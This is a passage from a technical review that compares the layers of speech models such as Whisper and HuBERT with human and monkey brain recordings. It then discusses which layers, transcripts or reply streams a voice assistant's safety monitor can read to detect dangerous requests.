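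In the traditional account, this pathway is a hierarchy in which each area processes the output of the one before. The comparison with a speech model is attractive because the model's layers are arranged similarly. In the alternative account, some areas receive their input by separate routes and work in parallel.

### What fMRI and ECoG measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can scan the whole brain in healthy volunteers, but it measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of neurons by several seconds. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) used scans that divide the brain into cubes 2.6 millimetres wide, called voxels, and record one image every two seconds, which is long enough for someone to say "turn off the heating".

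Electrocorticography (ECoG) records electrical activity from a grid of electrodes on the surface of the brain. In *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023) used electrodes 1.17 millimetres wide and 4 millimetres apart, sampled 3,052 times a second. They kept only the strength of the signal between 70 and 150 hertz, a common measure of how active nearby neurons are, and reduced it to 100 values a second. At that rate, the heating request would yield 150 values per electrode. Surgeons place these grids only in patients who need them, usually because of epilepsy or a brain tumour, and choose which areas to cover based on medical need. Studies therefore have few participants, and researchers can't choose where to record.

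Neither fMRI nor ECoG isolates single neurons. A voxel or an ECoG electrode reflects roughly 100,000 of them, according to *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* (Ahmed, Downer and colleagues, 2025). An area can therefore look uniform even if its neurons do quite different things.

### How a brain encoding model works

A brain encoding model is a regression that predicts recorded brain activity from a speech model's hidden states, much as a linear probe predicts a label from them. For example, a researcher could scan a volunteer's brain while they listen to many hours of stories, then test how well one layer of Whisper predicts the activity in one voxel.

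To compare a layer of Whisper with the brain, a researcher first runs the stories the volunteer heard through the model and saves that layer's hidden states. Whisper's encoder attends to later audio as well as earlier audio, so the hidden states could reflect words the volunteer hadn't yet heard. Antonello and colleagues avoid this by giving the encoder only the latest 16 seconds of audio and keeping only the layer's final hidden state. They then move the window forward by 100 milliseconds and repeat.

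The next step is to align the two in time. There are now ten hidden states a second but only one image every two seconds, so she smooths the hidden states down to the scanner's rate. Because the blood response lags, she also gives the regression the hidden states from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier. If $x(t)$ is the layer's vector at time $t$, the predicted response of the voxel is

$$\hat{y}(t) = \sum_{d \in \{2,4,6,8\}} \beta_d^\top\, x(t-d).$$

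She chooses the weights $\beta_d$ by ridge regression, which penalises large weights as well as errors:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_t \big(y(t) - \hat{y}(t)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_d \lVert \beta_d \rVert^2.$$

The penalty is necessary because there are so many weights. Whisper's largest encoder produces vectors of 1,280 numbers, so four delays make 5,120 weights for every voxel. Antonello and colleagues had about 33,000 images per volunteer to fit them.

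She then predicts the response to a story left out of the fitting, and correlates the prediction with the real response. Repeating this for each layer and voxel shows which layer best fits each part of the brain.

Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because the same brain responds a little differently each time it hears the same story. The noise ceiling estimates the best possible score from repeated recordings:

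$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{noise power}}{\text{signal power}}}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of repeats. If a voxel's noise is ten times as strong as its signal and the volunteer hears the test story ten times, the ceiling is about 0.71, so a measured correlation of 0.35 would be about half the ceiling. The correction matters when comparing brain areas, but it can't change which layer has the highest correlation within a single voxel, because the ceiling there is the same for every layer.

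Ahmed and colleagues explain that the regression should be linear because each layer is a nonlinear function of the layers below it. If the researcher allowed any nonlinear mapping, the mapping from layer 1 could perform the same computations as layers 2 to 9. Layer 1 could then predict whatever layer 9 predicts, and comparing the layers would mean very little.

### Early and late layers in fMRI

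Vaidya, Jain and Huth (2022), in *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech*, scanned six people as they listened to more than five hours of stories from a radio programme. They built encoding models from every layer of four self-supervised speech models, including wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and tested the encoding models on a ten-minute story.

Layer 9 of the 12-layer HuBERT predicted brain activity better than any other speech-model layer, both across the whole cortex and within the auditory cortex. Upper-middle layers also did best in the other models. Pasad and colleagues found that words were easiest to tell apart in the same HuBERT layer, but this coincidence doesn't show whether the match with the brain reflects meaning.

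To find out how the areas differ, Vaidya and colleagues made a table of scores for every voxel and layer, subtracted the average of each row and column, and looked for the main pattern in what remained. That pattern accounted for 57 percent of the remaining variation. It separated voxels that lower layers predicted relatively well from those that upper-middle layers predicted relatively well. The primary auditory cortex was at the lower-layer end, and the angular gyrus and precuneus were at the upper-middle end.

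Subtracting the averages removes layer 9's general advantage, so a voxel can fall at the "early" end even if layer 1 predicts it no better than layer 9 does. Vaidya and colleagues describe the lower layers as comparable to the upper-middle ones in primary auditory cortex and worse elsewhere.

They also measured how much the layers' predictions overlap with those from simpler features. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations achieved with two sets of features and $r_{12}$ is the correlation achieved with both together, the shared part is

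$$r_1^2 + r_2^2 - r_{12}^2.$$

Suppose a layer explains 9 percent of a voxel's variation, acoustic features explain 4 percent, and the two together still explain 9 percent. Then the shared part is 4 percent, and the acoustic features add nothing. This is roughly what happened with layer 9. Neither acoustic features nor features describing how the mouth forms each speech sound improved its predictions. The speech-sound features did improve layer 1's predictions, mainly in the side and rear of the temporal lobe. So layer 9, which fits the later areas, still keeps the acoustic information that matters for predicting the brain and adds more to it.

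Antonello and colleagues had only three volunteers but about 20 hours of scans from each. In WavLM, the upper-middle layers predicted brain activity best. In Whisper's encoder, predictions kept improving towards the top. The researchers suggest that this is because the encoder is only the first half of Whisper, so its top is the middle of the full model. For the largest version, whose encoder has 32 layers, they report results from layer 30.

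Increasing the number of training recordings tenfold improved the largest Whisper's average score by 144 percent, while increasing the encoder's size tenfold improved the score by about 32 percent. Weak predictions from a short recording session may therefore be due more to the limited data than to the layer.

They then combined Whisper's layers with a layer of LLaMA, a text model, letting each voxel have its own mixture of weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1. Whisper improved the predictions mainly in the auditory cortex, with a further gain in the area that controls the mouth. To summarise which of its layers mattered, they computed the centre of mass of the weights:

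$$C = \sum_i i\,\alpha_i.$$

This centre was at an earlier layer for the primary auditory cortex than for the areas around it. That supports the order Vaidya and colleagues found, but an average like this can mislead. If a voxel matched layers 4 and 28 equally and no other layer, its centre would still be layer 16.

### Not every audio model matches

A model can be good at an audio task and still predict brain responses badly. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) tested 19 models, nine built by other groups and ten they trained themselves. The brain data came from two fMRI experiments, with 8 and 20 participants, all of whom heard the same 165 two-second sounds, including speech, music, animals and everyday noises.

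All ten of the researchers' own models predicted brain responses better than a standard set of filters that respond to changes across frequency and time, but only about half of the outside models did. The outside models differed in design, training data and task, so it's hard to say why some failed. The researchers' own models allow cleaner comparisons. Those trained to recognise words or speakers in background noise predicted brain responses better than the same networks trained on clean recordings. Training on several tasks at once gave the best predictions overall.

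Among the 15 models that beat the filters, middle stages best predicted the primary auditory cortex and deeper stages best predicted the non-primary areas. Tuckute and colleagues divided the non-primary cortex into front, side and back regions. All three matched deeper stages than the primary cortex did, but there was no clear difference among them. The evidence therefore supports two broad levels of auditory cortex rather than a long series of steps.

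As a control, the researchers shuffled the trained weights within each stage. The shuffled networks predicted brain responses worse than the filters did, and the link between stages and regions disappeared. Tuckute and colleagues conclude that training is essential. Ahmed and colleagues argue that shuffling is too harsh a test, because it puts large trained weights in the wrong places and makes the network lose information. They instead gave networks fresh random weights, and with a suitable spectrogram as input, those networks did about as well as filters. Training still helped in both studies, but comparing trained networks with shuffled ones probably overstates the benefit.

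### From the auditory nerve to the superior temporal gyrus

Li and colleagues tried to follow the pathway from its beginning. They played 499 English sentences to nine patients with ECoG grids. They had no recordings from the auditory nerve or the midbrain, so they used established computer simulations of 50 nerve fibres and 100 midbrain neurons. For each site they divided the variation explained by a speech model's layer by the variation explained by a list of 208 acoustic and phonetic features:

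$$\text{score} = \frac{R^2_{\text{layer}}}{R^2_{\text{features}}}.$$

A score above 1 means that the layer predicts the site better than the list does. A higher score in one area doesn't mean that HuBERT fits that area better than another, because the score is a ratio and also rises when the list predicts poorly.

| Area | Source of the data | Best transformer layer of HuBERT (of 12) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
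| Auditory nerve | 50 simulated fibres | 1 | 1.40 |
| Inferior colliculus | 100 simulated neurons | 1 | 1.76 |
| Primary auditory cortex | 53 electrodes | 1, but no clear difference between layers | 1.03 |
| Superior temporal gyrus | 144 electrodes | 10 | 1.23 |

The first two steps in the apparent progression from layer 1 to layer 10 compare one computer model with another. In the brain recordings, only the superior temporal gyrus clearly matched one region of the network best. All the transformer layers matched the primary auditory cortex about equally well, and none matched it reliably better than the list of features did.

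Responses also vary within the superior temporal gyrus. At 83 electrodes, activity lasted through the sentence, and layers 6 to 12 predicted it about equally well, with a peak at layer 10. Another 61 electrodes responded mainly when a sentence began. Layer 5 scored highest for these, but only its advantage over the first layer was reliable.

To find out why deeper layers fit this area, Li and colleagues also measured how closely each layer's attention followed the preceding speech sounds and syllables. Deeper layers attended more to this context, and layers that did so predicted the superior temporal gyrus better. But the correlation rests on 12 layers, and anything else that increases with depth would produce a similar one.

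A comparison between languages gives better evidence that the match goes beyond acoustics. A HuBERT trained on English predicted English speakers' responses to English better than their responses to Mandarin, which they didn't understand. The gap in scores grew from 0.16 at the output of the convolutional layers to 0.31 at layer 10. A HuBERT trained on Mandarin predicted three Mandarin speakers' responses to Mandarin better than their responses to English, and this gap also grew with depth. Predictions from spectrogram features did not differ reliably between the languages. But in both comparisons the model was trained on the listeners' own language, so part of the gap may exist because a model represents its training language better, whoever is listening.

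After the researchers further trained their wav2vec 2.0 model to transcribe speech, its deep layers predicted activity in the non-primary auditory cortex less well than before.

### Whisper during conversation and a podcast

In the studies above, people listened without replying. *Deciphering language processing in the human brain through LLM representations* (Schain and Goldstein, 2025) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that recorded patients through electrodes in the brain during spontaneous conversation. For each word, the researchers took one vector from Whisper's encoder and one from its decoder, and used these vectors to predict the activity at each electrode from two seconds before the word began until two seconds after.

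When patients listened, the encoder's vectors best predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus soon after a word began. The decoder's vectors best predicted activity in Broca's area, and this match peaked a few hundred milliseconds later. When patients spoke, the order reversed. The decoder's vectors predicted activity in Broca's area first, about 500 milliseconds before the word. The encoder's vectors then predicted activity in the motor cortex, which controls speech movements, and finally in the superior temporal gyrus as patients heard their own voices.

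Each area also matched the other kind of vector, but less strongly. Schain and Goldstein call this a "soft hierarchy", in which speech areas carry some information about words and language areas carry some information about sound. Some overlap is unavoidable, because Whisper computes the decoder's vectors partly from the encoder's output. The comparison is also between a network that processes sound and one that writes text, so we can learn little from it about individual layers within the encoder.

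In *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding*, Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues (2026) compared the six encoder layers of a small version of Whisper. They used public recordings from 1,330 electrodes in nine patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. Layer 4 gave the best predictions of the recorded brain activity on average. Lower layers did best around the moment a word began, and middle layers afterwards.

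Ciferri and colleagues replaced linear regression with a small recurrent network, which processes the hidden states in order, and an attention step that matches them to moments in the brain recording. This improved the predictions. At four electrodes beside the left primary auditory cortex, the average correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.23 for a linear model that also kept the order of the hidden states. But this method has the problem that Ahmed and colleagues describe. The added network can do some of the same processing as Whisper's later layers, so the best Whisper layer found this way isn't strictly comparable with the best layer in a linear study.

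The timing results aren't clear evidence that listeners anticipate words. The predictions started to improve shortly before a word began, but the network received audio from up to two seconds after the start of the word, including sound the patient hadn't yet heard. Ciferri and colleagues also warn against treating the network's attention weights as measurements of the brain's delays.

### Evidence against a strict ladder

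Ahmed and colleagues recorded at a much finer scale than fMRI or ECoG allows, by lowering thin probes into the auditory cortex of three squirrel monkeys. Each recording site picked up the electrical spikes of a few neurons. The monkeys heard 499 English sentences from the collection Li and colleagues used, and several hundred monkey calls. Of 1,718 sites, 404 responded to speech consistently enough for the main analysis. The researchers used the layers of six speech recognition networks, including two versions of Whisper, to predict the number of spikes in each 50-millisecond window.

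As in people, deeper layers tended to best predict the non-primary sites. But the sites varied so much that the two groups largely overlapped, with many non-primary sites best matching shallow layers and many primary sites best matching deep ones. Averaging over 100,000 neurons would hide this variation, so averaging may partly explain why fMRI maps are tidier.

Squirrel monkeys don't understand English, so this study can't show where people recognise words. The monkeys' lack of English may also explain why the best-matching layers usually came before the middle of the network, lower than in most human studies. The top layers of a speech recogniser are specialised for producing letters, which doesn't help predict a monkey's brain activity. When the researchers trained wav2vec 2.0 on general sounds, without training it to transcribe speech, most of the decline in the upper layers' match to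 the brain disappeared.

The overlap suggests that the hierarchy is loose. Speech signals may also be able to bypass the primary auditory cortex. Li and colleagues cite anatomical work showing that the superior temporal gyrus receives some signals directly from the thalamus, and other work suggesting that it doesn't depend solely on the primary cortex. They also point out that their speech models fitted the superior temporal gyrus well and the primary cortex poorly, which would be odd if the gyrus only further processed the primary cortex's output.

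Some of their own data favour the serial account. Sound influenced the simulated nerve and midbrain responses for less than 100 milliseconds, the primary cortex for about 200, and some sites in the superior temporal gyrus for 300 or more. One would expect this gradual lengthening if each area combined the previous area's output over a longer period. The flat result for the primary cortex is also less secure than the others, because it comes from 53 electrodes and only four patients had an extra grid on the upper surface of the temporal lobe, where this area lies. The fMRI studies did find that earlier layers fitted the primary cortex relatively well.

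Matching layers to brain areas can't show whether the superior temporal gyrus needs input from the primary auditory cortex. Even if the gyrus received all its input straight from the thalamus and did complex processing of its own, deep layers would still predict its responses best. To find out, researchers would have to measure how the gyrus responds when the primary cortex is damaged or temporarily disrupted.

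### The pattern that survives

| Study | Recordings | Model | Early auditory areas | Later areas | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaidya and colleagues | fMRI, 6 people | HuBERT, 12 layers | Lower layers, relatively | Upper-middle layers | Layer 9 |
| Antonello and colleagues | fMRI, 3 people | Whisper's encoder | Earlier layers | Later layers | Near the top |
| Tuckute and colleagues | fMRI, 8 and 20 people | 15 audio models | Middle stages | Deeper stages | Varies by model |
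| Li and colleagues | ECoG, 9 English speakers | HuBERT, 12 layers | No clear preference | Layer 10 | Not averaged across areas |
| Schain and Goldstein | Electrodes in the brain | Whisper | Encoder | Decoder | Not compared by layer |
| Ciferri and colleagues | ECoG, 9 people | Whisper's encoder, 6 layers | Not separated by area | Not separated by area | Layer 4 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Probes, 3 monkeys | Six speech recognisers | Shallower layers, with wide overlap | Deeper layers, with wide overlap | Before the middle |

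On average, early layers best match early auditory areas, and deeper layers best match later ones. This pattern holds across several kinds of recording and many models, though the clearest evidence is for a difference between the primary auditory cortex and later areas. In people, the middle or upper-middle layers usually give the best overall fit. That result depends on which areas a study includes, because the primary auditory cortex is small and counts for little in an average over the whole cortex. If a study covered only that area, a lower layer might well fit best.

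The match also depends on the method of comparison. Besides regression, Tuckute and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which checks whether sounds that produce similar responses in the brain also produce similar responses in the model. Both methods matched the non-primary areas to deeper stages of the models than the primary area. But the best-matching stage under one method explained only 21 percent of the variation in the best-matching stage under the other. Switching between the two groups of listeners made far less difference, so the disagreement comes mostly from the methods and not from noise in the recordings.

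## Does a match with the brain show that a layer carries meaning?

Deeper layers of speech models tend to fit later areas of the brain, including some that neuroscientists associate with meaning. This fit alone doesn't show that the deeper layers carry meaning, because a layer can predict activity in a language area for other reasons. When a storyteller speeds up, for example, more words reach the listener each second, which can change both the listener's brain activity and the model's hidden states. A regression can then predict the brain activity from the hidden states even if the model represents nothing about what the words mean.

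The review *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* points out that predicting brain activity well doesn't prove that a model closely resembles the brain. Poor predictions are evidence against a close resemblance, because a model that had one would predict the brain's activity.

### Subtracting the sound features

The most serious objection comes from Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*. They wanted to explain why text models such as BERT predict activity in the early auditory cortex even though these models never receive sound. They used fMRI recordings of six people who had both listened to and read the same 11 stories. In the reading sessions, the words appeared one at a time, each for as long as it lasted in the spoken version. The researchers compared three text models (BERT, GPT-2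 and FLAN-T5) with two speech models (wav2vec 2.0 Base and Whisper-small).

Their method removes simple features from the hidden states and checks how much of the match with the brain survives. Let $W$ hold a layer's hidden states, with one row for each brain image, and let $L$ hold a low-level feature of the story at the same moments. A ridge regression predicts the hidden states from the feature, and the researchers keep only what it fails to predict:

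$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \lVert W - L\theta \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2, \qquad r = W - L\hat\theta.$$

They then fit a brain encoding model, the regression from hidden states to brain activity, on $r$ instead of $W$. The features include the number of letters, words and phonemes in each two-second stretch, the spectrogram, mouth movements, and which of 858 pairs of neighbouring speech sounds occur. Another set, the phonological features, contains 108 statistics about properties such as how vowel-like the sounds are.

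In the late language areas, which include the angular gyrus and parts of the temporal and frontal lobes, the text models kept most of their predictive power after the subtraction, while the speech models fell to chance. Removing the phonological features alone eliminated between 80 and 100 percent of wav2vec 2.0's match with these areas during listening. Giving the speech models up to 64 seconds of audio at a time, instead of two, didn't change the result. The speech models still kept a significant part of their match with the early auditory cortex, so they capture something about sound processing that the list of features lacks.

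The recordings of people reading show that a raw score can be misleading. The speech models predicted activity in the early visual cortex of people reading silently better than they predicted activity in the late language areas, but nobody would conclude from this that wav2vec 2.0 represents the shapes of letters. Oota and colleagues attribute the result to features that go together in speech and writing, because words with more phonemes usually have more letters.

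### What else the subtraction removes

The subtraction removes only linear traces of a feature, which is enough here because the brain encoding model is also linear. A more serious problem is that sounds and meanings are correlated. A list of the sound pairs in two seconds of speech nearly identifies the words, so subtracting it also removes some information about the words. There is evidence of this in BERT, a text-only model. Removing sound pairs from its hidden states reduced its match with the late language areas by 20 to 40 percent. The researchers suggest that many short words consist of little more than one such pair.

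The subtraction may therefore have removed some lexical meaning from the speech models along with the sound. But the text models kept most of their match with the brain after the same subtraction. If the speech models' layers had contained as much of the same kind of meaning, they should have kept more of their match too. I take the study as good evidence that these two speech models share little with the late language areas beyond what simple features can predict, and weaker evidence that they share nothing beyond it.

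The main results average all the layers of both speech models, so they could hide a match that remained in a single deep layer. For wav2vec 2.0, a layer-by-layer analysis makes this less likely, because removing the phonological features reduced the match throughout the network. The paper's appendix is slightly less absolute than its main text, reporting that the speech models retain about 10 to 15 percent in late language areas after letter and word counts are removed.

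Matches between text models and the brain need the same scrutiny. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, argue that weak methods and overlooked confounds can produce such matches. Paris and Finn (2026) give an example in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*. They isolated the directions in text models' hidden states that best predict listeners' brain activity, and found that these directions also predict how loud the speech was. The models had received only the transcript, so some properties of the words must correlate with loudness.

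*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) proposes a stricter standard and reserves the word "alignment" for results that meet it. Hidden states should predict new brain recordings better than nuisance features do, and the pattern of matches between model and brain should resemble the pattern between one person's brain and another's.

### Intrinsic dimension

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) respond to such doubts in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, where they argue that meaning does drive the match. Their main evidence comes from intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which a set of hidden states varies. Points along a coiled wire lie in three-dimensional space, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along the wire is enough to locate each one. Points on a crumpled sheet of paper have an intrinsic dimension of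 2.

The distances between neighbouring points reveal this number. If $r_k$ is the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and the points are spread evenly, then in $d$ dimensions

$$\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k} \approx 2^{1/d}.$$

Doubling the number of neighbours inside a circle on a flat sheet takes 1.41 times the radius, but in ten dimensions it takes only 1.07 times the radius. The researchers estimated $d$ for each layer from such ratios, using 10,000 audiobook clips for the speech models and 10,000 written passages for the text models.

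The study tested six text models and three speech encoders (two versions of WavLM and the encoder of Whisper's large version). The brain data came from three fMRI volunteers who had each listened to about 20 hours of stories and nine ECoG patients who had heard a podcast. Intrinsic dimension generally peaked in the middle layers of the text models and in deeper layers of the speech models. The layers near the peak also predicted brain activity best. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between a layer's intrinsic dimension and how well it predicted brain activity was 0.72 for fMRI and 0.43 for ECoG.

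Semantic information was also most readable near the peak. For text models, the tests included detecting when a noun had been replaced with a random one. For speech models, a probe had to predict the GloVe vector of the word being spoken. The speech test is weak because a layer can pass it by recognising words from their sound.

High dimension alone isn't enough for a good match with the brain. Cheng and colleagues gave each word in the stories a random code and expanded it into a space of high intrinsic dimension. As the dimension grew, the correlation with fMRI levelled off at about 0.04, while the best layers of the real models exceeded 0.1 with fewer dimensions. The researchers conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language. But the random codes contain neither the sound of a word nor its meaning, so this result can't show whether the brain match depends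 on sound or meaning.

### The speech models on their own

Six of the nine models process text, so the pooled results mostly describe text models. The table gives the speech results separately. Next-token error measures how badly a layer predicts the next word. If prediction explained the match with the brain, the correlations between this error and the match should be close to −1.

| Model (layers) | Layer with the highest dimension | Best layer, fMRI / ECoG | Dimension and brain match, fMRI / ECoG | Next-token error and brain match, fMRI / ECoG |
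|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM base-plus (12) | 9 | 10 / 7 | −0.14 / 0.21 | 0.85 / −0.09 |
| WavLM large (24) | 20 | 19 / 22 | 0.90 / 0.42 | 0.83 / 0.60 |
| Whisper large, encoder (32) | 30 | 32 / 31 | 0.97 / 0.64 | −0.98 / −0.64 |
| All three speech models | – | – | 0.40 / 0.29 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| All six text models | – | – | 0.88 / 0.83 | −0.63 / −0.31 |

The pooled correlations for speech, 0.40 and 0.29, are much weaker than those for text. Individual correlations also varied among the three fMRI volunteers, at −0.43, 0.45 and 0.51, though the negative one was not statistically significant.

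WavLM base-plus is the clearest exception. Its layer of highest dimension is close to the layers that best match the brain, but across all its layers, dimension and brain match are hardly related. Cheng and colleagues found that low-level similarity to the auditory cortex drives this model's brain match, and they cite Oota and colleagues' study as a precedent. Their own finding therefore supports the objection for one of their three speech models.

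In Whisper, intrinsic dimension, brain match and the ability to predict the next token all increase towards the top of the encoder. Next-token error therefore tracks the fMRI match as closely as intrinsic dimension does, and anything else that changes steadily with depth would track it about as well. Only WavLM large clearly supports the researchers' account, because its layers with high intrinsic dimension match the brain better, while its layers with low next-token error match it worse.

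Unlike Oota and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues never subtract the sound features from the speech models, even WavLM large, to see whether the match in late language areas survives. They also acknowledge that intrinsic dimension measures how many ways hidden states vary but doesn't identify those ways. Their evidence for meaning is convincing for text models, but for speech encoders it could largely reflect word recognition.

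### Training speech models on brain recordings

Another approach is to train a speech model to predict brain activity and see whether it gets better at handling meaning. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) did this with small versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's encoder.

The researchers trained a separate model for each of eight people, using brain recordings made while that person listened to 6.4 hours of stories. For every stretch of audio, the model averaged its output vectors, and a linear layer used the average to predict the responses of 30,000 to 50,000 voxels. Training adjusted the transformer layers to reduce the squared error of these predictions.

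Brain-tuning improved the match with late language areas by about 30 percent for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly for Whisper. The match with the primary auditory areas did not improve significantly for any of the three models. Training on brain images from the wrong moments made the models worse, so the gain depended on correctly pairing sound with brain activity.

Moussa and colleagues also repeated the subtraction test. If $B_o$ is the match before they remove a low-level feature and $B_r$ is the match afterwards, the feature's impact is

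$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{B_o - B_r}{B_o}.$$

If the match drops from 0.30 to 0.03, the impact is 90 percent. In late language areas, brain-tuning reduced the average impact in all three model families, including Whisper. This result is the most direct answer to Oota and colleagues because it uses their test. But it applies only to the tuned models, and voice assistants use encoders without this training.

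The gains on other tasks are harder to interpret. The tuned models did better at speech recognition and at identifying phonemes, single words and 46 kinds of spoken command. Emotion recognition improved slightly in one model family and got slightly worse in the other two. The biggest gains were in identifying phonemes and in phonetic sentence type, a task in which the model sorts sentences from a speech collection into three groups: those that bring out differences in dialect, those that pack many sounds into few words, and those that are more natural and varied. Moussa and colleagues call both tasks semantic because training on a text model's hidden states also improves them, but neither task tests whether a model can identify what a sentence means. The command task comes closer, but a model can do well on such tasks by recognising words.

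Comparing near-homophones with words of related meaning is a better test. The gap between the two kinds of pair narrowed in the late layers of the brain-tuned models but not in the original models. Brain-tuning thus seems to have made the late layers somewhat less dominated by sound.

Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *BrainWavLM*, trained small add-on weights in the first nine layers of WavLM Base+, using 18 to 20 hours of fMRI from each of three people. This improved the model's predictions of brain activity by an average of 12.5 percent. GloVe word vectors became easier to predict, especially from the deeper layers, and acoustic features became harder to predict from the later ones. For comparison, they also trained the same network to predict the hidden states of the text model LLaMA. That improved brain prediction by 11.1 percent and, by layer 9, helped about as much with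 GloVe vectors. Training on a text model's hidden states can therefore provide most of the same benefit without fMRI data.

Vattikonda and colleagues also trained the network on the auditory cortex alone. Predictions for the rest of the cortex still improved by 11 percent, compared with 13 percent after training on the whole cortex. They take this as a sign that what the network learns from a low-level area generalises to higher ones. But because predictions in language areas can improve without training on those areas, the improvement is weaker evidence of meaning.

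Cheng and colleagues used the same procedure on the same kind of WavLM model and found that intrinsic dimension rose along with brain prediction and the GloVe score. But when they trained on Llama's hidden states instead, brain prediction and the GloVe score improved without any rise in intrinsic dimension, so evidently neither improvement requires one.

Brain-tuning can also change which layer best matches a given brain area. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) found that in the original wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, the same layer best matched both the late language areas and the primary auditory areas. After tuning, the late layers matched the language areas best and became worse at matching the auditory ones. Phonemes were also easiest to decode from the late layers after tuning, while the decoding of word identity barely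 changed.

Moussa and Toneva (2025) made the method more practical in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* by training one model on three people's brain recordings together. With only about a fifth as much data from a new listener, this model equaled the original model's match to the brain, and with all the data the match improved by up to 50 percent. They tested it on only two other tasks, phonemes and phonetic sentence type, and it did no better on them than a model trained on a text model's hidden states.

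### From a brain match to a monitor

The layer that best predicts activity in the brain's language areas may not be the right one for a monitor to read when checking for dangerous requests. Even if those areas process meaning, the match may come from sound or word recognition, as it seems to in some speech encoders. A match based on meaning would still be weak evidence that the layer encodes the particular distinction the monitor needs.

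The brain score is an average over many minutes of stories. A layer could lose the difference between "turn off the heating" and "don't turn off the heating" and still predict most of the brain activity, because few moments in a story depend on negation. The match may also involve only a small part of the layer. Paris and Finn predicted brain activity as well with 1 to 3 percent of the dimensions of text models' hidden states as with all of them. A probe for dangerous requests might rely on the other dimensions, and then the brain score would not show how well the probe works.

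Brain recordings can still help narrow the search. They provide independent evidence, since their errors differ from those of a probe trained on labels. In WavLM large, the layers that best match brain recordings are 19 for fMRI and 22 for ECoG, and Pasad and colleagues found that layer 20 was best at telling words apart. This agreement makes it more credible that something related to words peaks in this range. It would be reasonable to test those layers first in a monitor for spoken words, along with a few lower ones as a check.

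Evidence from text models is more relevant to the meaning of a request, because most audio-language models contain a text model. Cheng and colleagues found that the layers 40 to 70 percent of the way up their text models predicted brain activity best. Yang and colleagues found that the request was most readable in layers 7 to 14 of the 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni's language model, roughly a quarter to half of the way up. These ranges overlap only partly, and the models in the brain studies received text rather than speech. If brain prediction and a test on spoken requests point to different layers, a developer should trust the test, run on the model they plan to use.

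None of these recordings provides evidence about harm or intent, because the volunteers were listening to stories and podcasts, not judging whether a request was dangerous or what a speaker planned to do with the answer. A brain encoding model also leaves the speech model unchanged, so it can't show which information the assistant acts on or whether it will refuse. The word "alignment" can obscure this because it has two meanings. *Alignment of auditory artificial networks with massive individual fMRI brain data* distinguishes "brain alignment", which means better prediction of brain activity, from "human alignment", which means behaving as people intend. The paper cites a proposal that brain alignment could support human alignment by making behaviour more robust, but it describes the gains that earlier studies found on other tasks as modest at best.

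A brain-tuned encoder might still be a better basis for a monitor than an ordinary one, particularly for requests in unfamiliar wordings. But Moussa and colleagues found that the benefit shrinks as models get larger. The later layers also lose acoustic detail, which could make a child's voice or a frightened tone harder to detect there. A developer could compare probes on three versions of the same encoder: the original, one tuned on brain recordings and one tuned on a text model's hidden states. Unless the brain-tuned version performs clearly better, the text-tuned one is more practical because it needs no brain recordings.

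## What can a monitor see in the transcript, the encoder, the language model and the spoken reply?

A monitor can read a voice assistant at eight points, from a transcript of the caller's words to the sound of the reply. A company that uses a model through an API can usually reach only the incoming audio, a transcript of it, and the text and audio of the reply, because the layers in between run on the provider's servers.

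| Reading point | What it offers | What it misses | Delay | Needs the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate transcript | The caller's words, in a form any text filter accepts | Tone, age, most background sounds | May arrive after the reply has begun | No |
| Speech encoder | Sounds, words, the speaker's voice | Earlier conversation, developer's instructions | One chunk of audio | Yes, unless the monitor runs its own encoder |
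| Connector | Everything the language model receives of the sound | The same context | Almost none beyond the encoder's | Yes |
| Early language-model layers | Tone and speaker | The request as a whole | Slightly more | Yes |
| Middle language-model layers | The request in its context | Faint vocal cues | Complete only after the caller's last word | Yes |
| Late language-model layers | The output the model is about to produce | Some of the caller's voice | Just ahead of the output | Yes |
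| Reply text | The assistant's words | Its voice, tone and stray sounds | Ahead of the speech or alongside it | No |
| Reply audio | The assistant's voice, tone and stray sounds | Harmful wording, unless the monitor transcribes it | Needs a short stretch of sound | No |

The entries for the language model are rough, since the right depth varies from model to model.

### A separate transcript

The simplest monitor runs a speech recogniser on the caller's audio and passes the words to a text filter. It works with any assistant, and a good recogniser can handle noise better than an audio-language model. It may be all a developer needs to catch harmful requests made in plain words.

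The transcript's main weakness is what the recogniser leaves out. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) introduces VoxParity, a test built from 183 scenarios. In nearly all of them, the caller's words stay the same while the sound changes, and the right action changes with it. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected on Friday while a medical monitor beeps in the background. Whisper's transcripts left out 11 of 13 such background sounds and 35 of 36 second voices, such as a person coaching the caller, which American fraud guidance treats as a warning sign.

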